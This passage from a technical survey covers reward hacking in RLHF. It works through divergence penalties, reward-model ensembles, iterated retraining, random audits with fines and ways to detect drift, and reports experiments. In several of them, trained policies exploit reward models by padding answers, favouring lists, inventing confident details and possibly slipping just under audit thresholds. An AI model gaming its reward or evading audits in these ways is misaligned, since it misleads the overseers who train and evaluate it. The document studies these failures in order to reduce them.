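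Early stopping can help a lot. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using a variant of GRPO. They used a gold model to measure how often its summaries beat human-written ones. This win rate was 15.7% before training, 55.8% at its peak and 21.0% at the end, so stopping at the peak would have left it about 35 points higher. The run already had a KL penalty, whose strength the researchers had chosen from six candidates by the final gold win rate. They also needed the gold model to find the peak.

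### A penalty on the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL divergence charges little for making a very rare response common. When errors follow a power law, as in the earlier example, a policy can make an overrated response a billion times more likely, give it once in a thousand times, and pay only about 0.02 nats. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, recommends penalizing the chi-squared divergence from a base policy $\pi_0$ instead:

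$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] - 1$$

This averages the ratio itself and not its logarithm. In the same example it comes to $0.001 \times 10^9$, or one million.

The paper proves a guarantee for this divergence. Let $c$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's responses. Let $\tilde G$ and $G$ be the policy's gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations. Then

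$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The bound follows from writing the proxy as $c$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has variance $1-c^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the remainder can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy's gain. Subtracting this amount from the proxy's gain and dividing by $c$ gives the bound. With a correlation of 0.8 and a $\chi^2$ of 4, a policy that gains 1.8 on the proxy has gained at least $(1.8 - 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75$ in true reward.

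The matching guarantee for KL divergence, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, requires the error to have thin tails. This one requires only finite variance, so it also covers many errors with heavier tails, though not the power law in the example.

The guarantee runs out quickly, however. For best-of-n, $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ when ties are negligible. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the guaranteed gain is positive only when the correlation exceeds these values:

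| Samples $n$ | Proxy gain | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

A policy can still improve outside these limits. For example, it improves for any $n$ if quality and error are independent and normal. The table shows only how little a developer can guarantee from the correlation alone.

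Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a language model with a learned reward, on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations (traffic, COVID-19 and insulin dosing) and on a toy gridworld. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. In the insulin simulation, a policy could stay close by that measure, giving slightly less insulin each time, while the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized differences in the situations the policy reaches as well as in its actions. The table shows median true reward over five runs at the best-performing penalty strength.

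| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Every penalty prevented the severe failure seen without one. The choice of divergence hardly mattered for the language model, since the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. The second change makes no difference for the language model, because a single answer doesn't lead to later situations. It made a large difference for insulin and could matter for language-model agents that use tools over many steps. The researchers didn't train the language model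 on its "true" reward, a larger reward model, because they had found that a policy could hack that too.

As with early stopping, they chose the best penalty strength using true reward. But the theory suggests setting it to the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which a developer could estimate from a sample of labeled responses.

### What a limit on drift costs

Limiting drift also limits improvement, because the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ applies to quality as well as error. In the simulations, policies trained with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on true reward for traffic and insulin, but only 11% for COVID-19. Some of the COVID-19 shortfall arose because the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns.

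Developers of reasoning models want their policies to end up far from where they started. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training such models, drops the KL term for this reason. To avoid reward hacking, the system also checks final answers with a program instead of a learned reward model, which makes drift less dangerous.

Even then, the penalty can have other uses. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a strength of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *APO* (2025) found that without the penalty, models that reason about images learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks but worse on general benchmarks.

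A common compromise is to replace the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the policy in training, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopted this because the KL term came to dominate the loss in long runs, so the policy barely changed. But resets remove the limit on total drift. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, so after $i$ stages the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,ir/\tau}$. A single stage with a penalty of $\tau/i$ would produce the same policy. If scores start out normal with a standard deviation of 1 and $\tau = 1$, each stage adds 1 point to the average score, while the divergence from the original policy after $i$ stages is $i^2/2$ nats, which is 0.5 nats after one stage and 50 after ten.

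The path a policy takes during training can matter even when the endpoint is the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, with a learned reward model, resetting the reference policy worked better than either a constant weak penalty or a penalty that weakened on a matching schedule. The paper attributes this to each new reference keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved accurate.

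*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that first trained on a fixed dataset and then continued with reinforcement learning against a learned reward. It found that staying closer to the reference policy in the first stage could make reward hacking worse in the second, although developers usually assume it makes the second stage safer.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Limits on drift treat every departure from the starting policy alike. An ensemble, meaning several reward models that score the same response, can give some indication of which departures to trust. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, compares three rules for turning $m$ scores into one:

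- *Mean:* $\bar r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i r_i$
- *Lowest score:* $\min_i r_i$
- *Variance penalty:* $\bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$

Suppose three reward models score three answers. One answer is ordinary and sound. Another is worthless but contains a phrase that the first model greatly overrates. The third is excellent but unusual, and the last model doesn't recognize its merit. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and invented scores, the rules give:

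| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Worthless | 4.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.40 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| Excellent | 3.0, 2.4, 0.6 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.48 |

The mean ranks the worthless answer above the sound one because a single large error is enough to raise it. The other two rules rank the sound answer higher. But the lowest score also ranks the excellent answer below the sound one, so a policy trained on it would learn to avoid any answer that one of the models underrates.

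*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules approximate a single formula, $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where the average runs over the possible values of the reward. The formula gives the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is very small. For intermediate $\beta$, the first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, the full formula gives the worthless answer 0.49. The variance penalty gives it −0.29, which is lower than any of the three models' scores, because it penalizes a score far above the mean as much as one equally far below.

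Reward models' scores also need a common zero point to be comparable, because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves each model's zero point arbitrary. Differing zero points don't change which answer has the highest mean score across models, but they make the lowest score across models meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

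### Results with small reward models and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To imitate people's frequent disagreement about which answer is better, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels in some runs. Each ensemble had five reward models that shared their pretraining and comparisons. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

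In the main runs, each reward model had 44 million parameters. With best-of-n on up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Quality never fell with the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean score when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced the fall but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing the fall took a penalty twenty times as strong, which lowered final quality. An ensemble therefore lets the policy drift further before a limit is needed.

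The scores also showed how the cautious rules work. With noisy labels and the mean as reward, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5 times during PPO training, as the policy moved toward answers that some of them overrated. With the variance penalty, disagreement grew by only about 20%. Reward models with 1.3 billion parameters still benefited from pooling, so the gain isn't limited to very small models.

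### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference labels. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

These models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the models made their rankings of its answers diverge further, especially under a weak KL penalty, and held-out accuracy did not reveal this divergence.

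Pooling reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. When the largest reward models were used to choose among sampled summaries, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single model. In reinforcement learning, scores from a larger reward model used for evaluation fell mostly when the policy was trained against a single model. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, they fell only when the members were of the smallest size. But the evaluation model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members, and evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not, showed more hacking.

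Averaging the reward models' scores worked about as well as any rule here, and taking the lowest score worked worse. Coste and colleagues had found the cautious rules safer, possibly because they used such small models. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with their smaller models, where individual scores vary more.

Some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, the policy wrote roughly half of its answers as lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since omitting a number avoids getting it wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores didn't prevent them.

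The variance of an average shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of $m$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average error has $m$ terms with variance $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ cross terms with covariance $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $m^2$, so its variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

At a correlation of 0.6, five models leave 68% of the error variance, and no number of models leaves less than 60%. If more varied pretraining lowered the correlation to 0.3, five models would leave 44%, which is less than any number of models could reach at 0.6.

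We can use the same numbers to calculate how much additional drift an ensemble allows when errors have thin tails. The most a policy can then gain from error is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so cutting the variance to 68% lets $K$ grow by 47% before this maximum returns to its original value. An unlimited number of models would let $K$ grow by 67%, while five models with independent errors would let it grow fivefold.

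Pooling also changes which errors the policy exploits. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the shared part accounts for 60% of the error variance in a single model, but $0.6/0.68$, or 88%, in an average of five. The variance penalty can't help with shared errors, because the members' expected disagreement depends only on the errors they don't share. If all three models in the earlier example had given the worthless answer 4 points, it would have won under every rule, with no sign of uncertainty.

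Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers unlike any in the training data, where all the members extrapolate the same way. A heavily optimized policy tends to produce answers of the second kind.

### Cheaper pooling and single-model estimates

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and then average their weights into one network, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter network three output layers, and found that this countered the fall in gold reward under PPO. However, averaging weights works only for networks that remain similar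 enough to combine, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that research on it has covered only models with the same pretraining. These methods therefore save compute but give up diversity in pretraining, which helped most.

A different approach estimates uncertainty from a single reward model by asking how unfamiliar a response is. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the vector $e$ that the reward model's last layer converts into a score. They measure

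$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$$

where the matrix $M$ summarizes the vectors of all the responses in the training comparisons and $b$ is a constant. The value is small if the training data contained many similar vectors and large if they contained few. In tests with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, $U$ from one 7-billion-parameter reward model tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did.

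Their training method, AdvPO, considers the last-layer weights that are plausible given the data and finds those that give the policy the smallest average lead over a set of reference answers. It then trains the policy against those weights. This is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately, because no single set of weights is the worst one for every response. GPT-4 and human labelers compared the results. On summaries, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with PPO and lost 18%. Against a PPO policy that used the same reference answers, it won 55% and lost 39%, so the reference answers explain much of the gain. On a dialogue dataset, it won 31% of comparisons with plain PPO, lost 20% and tied the rest.

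Eisenstein and colleagues object that this kind of estimate covers only the uncertainty from having few comparisons. If pretraining gave the network misleading features, $U$ can be small while the score is badly wrong.

Several 2026 papers build uncertainty into training in other ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) feeds a calibrated uncertainty estimate for each response into GRPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards where models or human annotators disagree. This method cut reward hacking by 93.6% in small gridworlds, but those are weak evidence about language.

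### Protecting the direction of each update

Ono and colleagues argue that the most harmful errors in GRPO and its variants are those that put a response on the wrong side of its group's average score, because training then changes its probability in the wrong direction. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the last layer's weights would have to move before response $j$ changed sides:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

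Here $A_j$ is the response's score minus the group average, $h_j$ is the vector that enters the last layer, and $\bar h$ is the group's average vector. The method multiplies the response's influence on the update by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average, but their vectors are at distances 1 and 5 from the group's average. Then $\Delta_j$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first keeps 60% of its influence. The second gets a weight of −1, so training discourages it even though the reward model scored it above average.

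The table shows how often each method's answers beat the reference answers, as scored by a gold model. BSPO is an earlier method meant to keep the policy among responses that its previous behavior supports.

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Qwen 3B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
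| GRPO variant alone | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training had collapsed. It added about a point where ordinary training already worked, as with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on one task BSPO did much better. It still needed the KL penalty, because gold reward collapsed when that penalty was very weak. The researchers chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, so a developer without a gold model should expect smaller gains.

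The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all the summarization tasks, which conflicts with the results of Coste and colleagues. To keep the total size similar, its three members were smaller than the single reward model, but an ensemble of three full-sized models did no better for Pythia 1B (5.9%). The two experiments used different tasks, optimizers and data, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflict, and a developer can't assume that pooling will help.

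### Policies larger than their graders

Some of these experiments used policies much larger than the reward models. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped even with their smallest reward models, which had 7 million parameters, about one two-hundredth as many as the policy. Ono and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy against a 1-billion-parameter reward model. SignCert-PO won 89.0% of comparisons and ordinary training won 87.3%, in a single run of each. The smaller reward model evidently remained useful against the larger policy under ordinary training, which left SignCert-PO little room to improve on it. In the AdvPO experiments, the policy and the reward model both had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers left models of around 70 billion to future work.

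None of these policies could reason about how its grader works, as later models do, so size is a poor measure of the strength that matters most here. An ensemble is good at removing accidental errors, such as one reward model overrating a particular phrase, which a policy finds by trying many responses. A policy that infers what graders tend to reward, such as lists, confident claims or a show of thoroughness, would target errors that most reward models share. Averaging their scores would then offer little protection, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it is.

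## Detecting a drifted reward model and retraining it

New comparisons can correct an error that every reward model shares. If a policy has learned to pad its answers, people who compare padded answers with shorter ones will often choose the shorter ones, and a reward model trained on those choices will stop favoring padding. Pooling the existing models can't remove such an error, because nothing in the comparisons they learned from contradicts it.

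### The retraining cycle

Iterated RLHF repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a while.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the new policy.
3. Have people, or a judge that developers trust, compare them.
4. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons, then go back to training the policy.

Developers have to decide how often to retrain the reward model. Long gaps between updates give the policy more time to exploit each reward model, while short ones require labelers to keep up with training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes an algorithm that interleaves updates of the reward model and the policy. It did better than both collecting all the feedback in advance and online methods without a reward model. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), each iteration first updates the reward model on samples with human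 labels, then uses it to score the rest of the data, so people don't have to label everything.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep old comparisons when they retrain the reward model. These comparisons cover responses that the policy may no longer give, but without them the reward model could stop penalizing an earlier trick, and the policy could return to it. Developers must also choose which version of the policy to start each round from. Continuing from the latest version keeps its improvements along with any bad behavior it has learned, while restarting from the original discards both.

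### What the one-round law predicts for several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning law to this cycle. In one round, gold reward at distance $d$ is $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. Suppose that a developer divides the same distance into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$ and retrains the reward model after each one. If every round follows the same law, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

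Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. The slope of the total is $\alpha - \beta\log(d/k) - \beta$, which is zero at

$$d = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At that point the bracket on the left equals $\beta$, so the peak gold reward is $\beta k\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, or $k$ times the peak for one round. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Rounds | Gold reward at $d = 2.72$ | Distance at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Peak gold reward |
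|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 5.44 | 30 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 10.87 | 118 | 5.44 |

The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, so the fourth round gains as much as the first, even though the policy has already made the easy improvements. This is hard to believe over many rounds. If gold scores are normally distributed, an average of 5.44 means that the typical response is as good as the best of about 40 million responses from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds.

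It also assumes that distances add up, which happens when every round pushes the policy in the same direction. A retrained reward model should push it in a different direction. If each round moved at right angles to the others, four rounds of 2.72 would end at a distance of 5.44 instead of 10.87. That would move the peak without changing its height, so the assumption of constant coefficients matters more.

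The last assumption is that the labels stay correct. Labels from a gold model are correct by definition, but labels from people can be wrong, as the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp the ball showed. The next section discusses whether people can label work beyond human ability. Even with perfect labels, retraining does not reduce the losses already included in $\alpha$, such as those from ordinary noise in the scores.

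### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of labelers. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models 70 or 160 million. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps under a very weak KL penalty. They compared several options for each design choice:

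| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | Newest only, average score, lowest score, or average weights | Little difference between the newest model and the averages at 70 million parameters |
| Policy's starting point | The original, the latest, or a blend of old and new weights | The original was the most reliable |

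Retraining the reward model helped a great deal. In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence however the researchers combined the comparisons, as long as training restarted from the original policy. This was true even when the reward model saw only the newest comparisons, so the gain doesn't come only from more data. Comparisons on the policy's recent responses help more than the same number of old ones.

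The gains shrank with each round and began to level off after three. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every design. Average scores also made the reward models look better than they were. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they moved apart again at high divergence in every round.

These results are evidence against constant coefficients, but they don't test the formula directly. The best design reset the policy to its starting point each round, so its distance from that point didn't accumulate across rounds. The design closest to the formula continued from the latest policy and did worst. It overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending old and new weights led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized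 most didn't recover.

The formula allows for such a failure because only short rounds produce a gain. With the same illustrative values, the gain from a single round falls back to zero at a distance of 7.4. Four rounds of length 8 would each lose 0.32, for a total loss of 1.27, while four rounds of length 2.72 would gain 5.44 in total. A developer who continues from the latest policy therefore has to notice the drift and stop each round before much damage occurs. Restarting from the original policy makes late detection less harmful but limits how far the policy can improve.

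Larger reward models made the other options more competitive. At 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score from all the reward models so far worked almost as well as keeping all the comparisons. Wolf and colleagues expect that blending weights could eventually work as well as restarting from the original policy, since larger reward models also reduce overoptimization in each round.

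### When retraining fails to correct the error

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy determines what data its next reward model is trained on. They argue that standard training ignores this influence, and that retraining on exploitative responses can then reinforce the reward model errors that those responses exploit.

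Their analysis starts from what one more training step does to a score. If a reward model gives a response the score $r$ and its true value is $U$, a step of size $\eta$ on the squared error changes the score by about

$$-\eta\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2$$

where $\nabla r$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. An overrated response loses points and an underrated one gains them. A policy that looked ahead to its next reward model would therefore avoid overrated responses, so the researchers add an estimate of this effect to the reward. One version needs the true preferences. The other uses only the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model, and treats a falling score as a sign that the response was overrated.

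They tested both on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 iterations, using another language model to supply the true preferences. A judge then compared answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with true preferences beat standard retraining 63% of the time, and the version without them won 55%. The latter tied in 374 of its 817 comparisons, so most of the benefit depended on true preferences, which developers lack.

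The collapse is less general than the theory suggests. In small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent true quality, and larger reward models made standard retraining work much better. The Llama experiment trained only the reward model's last layer. The correction also relies on accurate labels. If labelers can get the verdict $U$ wrong, looking ahead favors responses that will mislead them.

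In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained policies for clinical counseling and creative writing, identified the tricks the policies had learned, and retrained the reward model on them, but hacking still occurred. The reward model's accuracy on the original test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, so that test could not show whether the retraining had worked.

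A method called Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts a penalty for each reward-hacking trick it detects, updating the list of tricks during training. This let policies train for longer and produce better responses by the end. Without the penalties, the tricks spread to most responses and even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Dynalize can penalize only tricks that have already appeared and that it recognizes, and the experiments covered one narrow task at a time.

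### Updating the reward model without new labels

Labeling is the expensive part of retraining, so some methods try to do without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model receives each response along with the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors that the policy computes while processing the response. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. An extra loss term pushes the scores of responses to the same prompt further apart. R2M updates only the scoring layer and a small module that processes the hidden states, so retraining takes little compute.

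The table shows win rates with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.8% | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 26.0% | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Updated scoring layer, no hidden states | 27.0% | 31.8% | 66.9% |
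| R2M | 31.2% | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the gain, so the hidden states seem to contain something useful. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

However, R2M's training pairs come from its own scores. If it gives a worthless answer the top score in a group, the update trains it to prefer that answer. Other training pairs and the hidden states may outweigh such mistakes on average, but no outside information corrects them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a related method that first discards responses with ambiguous scores but has the same limitation. Huang and colleagues also didn't track a gold score as optimization pressure increased, so their results show that R2M produces better policies in a training run of ordinary length, but not that it postpones the eventual decline.

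### Equal accuracy, opposite failures

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a policy's reward is real. They put proxy and gold scores on a common scale and calculated

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

The measure is 0 if all of the gain is real and 1 if none of it is. Small Qwen and Llama policies were trained for 600 steps against either a Qwen or a Llama reward model, with three runs of each combination. Both reward models agreed with the gold labels on 79.8% of held-out pairs.

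The researchers then asked the policies ordinary factual questions, and questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Proxy gain without quality | Factual questions left unanswered | Invents details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
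| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, and the policies trained against it supplied them. Both policies already invented details most of the time before training, so this mainly strengthened an existing habit. The Llama model gave higher scores to responses that seemed diligent, and the policies trained against it developed a new habit of explaining how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

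In one Qwen run, the share of the gain in reward model score that gold reward didn't match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Ordinary noise in the scores would have kept that share roughly constant. Gold reward leveled off without falling, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. The policies also didn't become more sycophantic. The reward models failed to penalize agreement with a user's mistake, but they didn't reward it either, so training didn't reinforce it.

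More training data made the reward models harder to exploit. When the researchers selected the best of 64 samples, the unbacked share averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17% for those trained on 80,000. Shared pretraining mattered much less. Reward models scored responses from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but policies exploited reward models from their own family no more than those from other families.

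### Audits during training

The same researchers tested a way to use accurate labels without retraining the reward model. During training, they audited a small share of responses, replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracting a fine if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance. They varied the audit probability $p$ and the fine $F$ but kept $pF = 1$, so the average fine for a violation was always the same. Two judge models then compared the trained Qwen policy's answers with those it gave before training.

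| Share audited | Fine | Audits in the whole run | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 15,400 | about 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, and the variance of the fine helps explain why. If a violation of 1 point is fined $F$ with probability $p$, the variance is $pF^2 - (pF)^2$, which equals $F - 1$ when $pF = 1$. The variance is 49 with a fine of 50 but only 4 with a fine of 5. With rare audits, a few responses that happened to receive a large fine dominated each update.

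Audits at a 5% rate without a fine reached a win rate of 68.0%, so most of the benefit at that rate came from the fine, not the extra gold scores. Two common remedies did worse than no audits. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and taking the lower of the Qwen and Llama reward models' scores lowered it to 61.4%.

The researchers also tried auditing only suspicious responses, meaning those that the Qwen reward model scored far above the Llama one. This gave the highest win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%, but it used more audits than planned, and the benefit per audit was about the same as with random audits. The policy may have started to evade the audits. Just below the audit threshold, the researchers found 3.7% more responses than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits, though this difference could be chance (confidence interval −0.2 to 7.6 points).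 The policy also triggered more audits over time, so any evasion was slight. A more capable policy might learn such a threshold much better, so it makes sense to keep some audits random.

### Noticing drift in time

Accuracy on a fixed test set would not have distinguished the Qwen reward model from the Llama one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead because it isn't measured on the current policy's responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark predicted which reward model would lead to a better policy much less reliably than accuracy on responses to the training prompts did.

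Test accuracy has some value. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence of this in their results on held-out loss, and Frick and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on human preferences predicted the results of RLHF better than other benchmark measures did. Better accuracy in such comparisons may reflect a better reward model overall, but it doesn't predict which behavior will go wrong, or when.

Developers can check for drift by collecting a small number of new labels on the policy's current responses. Suppose the reward model scores the new policy 2 points above the old one on every prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers should then prefer the new response 88% of the time. If they prefer it in only 60% of 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Repeating this test during training would show when the scores stop matching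 people's preferences, but it would miss errors that the labelers share.

Some signals of drift need no labels. In the audit experiment, a fixed threshold on the gap between the Qwen and Llama scores flagged 5% of responses at the start and 8.2% during training. The method of Gauthier and colleagues uses another signal, a sharp fall in scores after retraining. A developer could use either to decide when to pay for new labels, but a steady signal doesn't mean that the reward model is accurate.

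### Predicting a failure before training

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied reward models that judge from a camera view whether a robot has followed an instruction. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using one such model, Robometer, as the reward. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they instead based the reward on the simulator's own record of success, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance.

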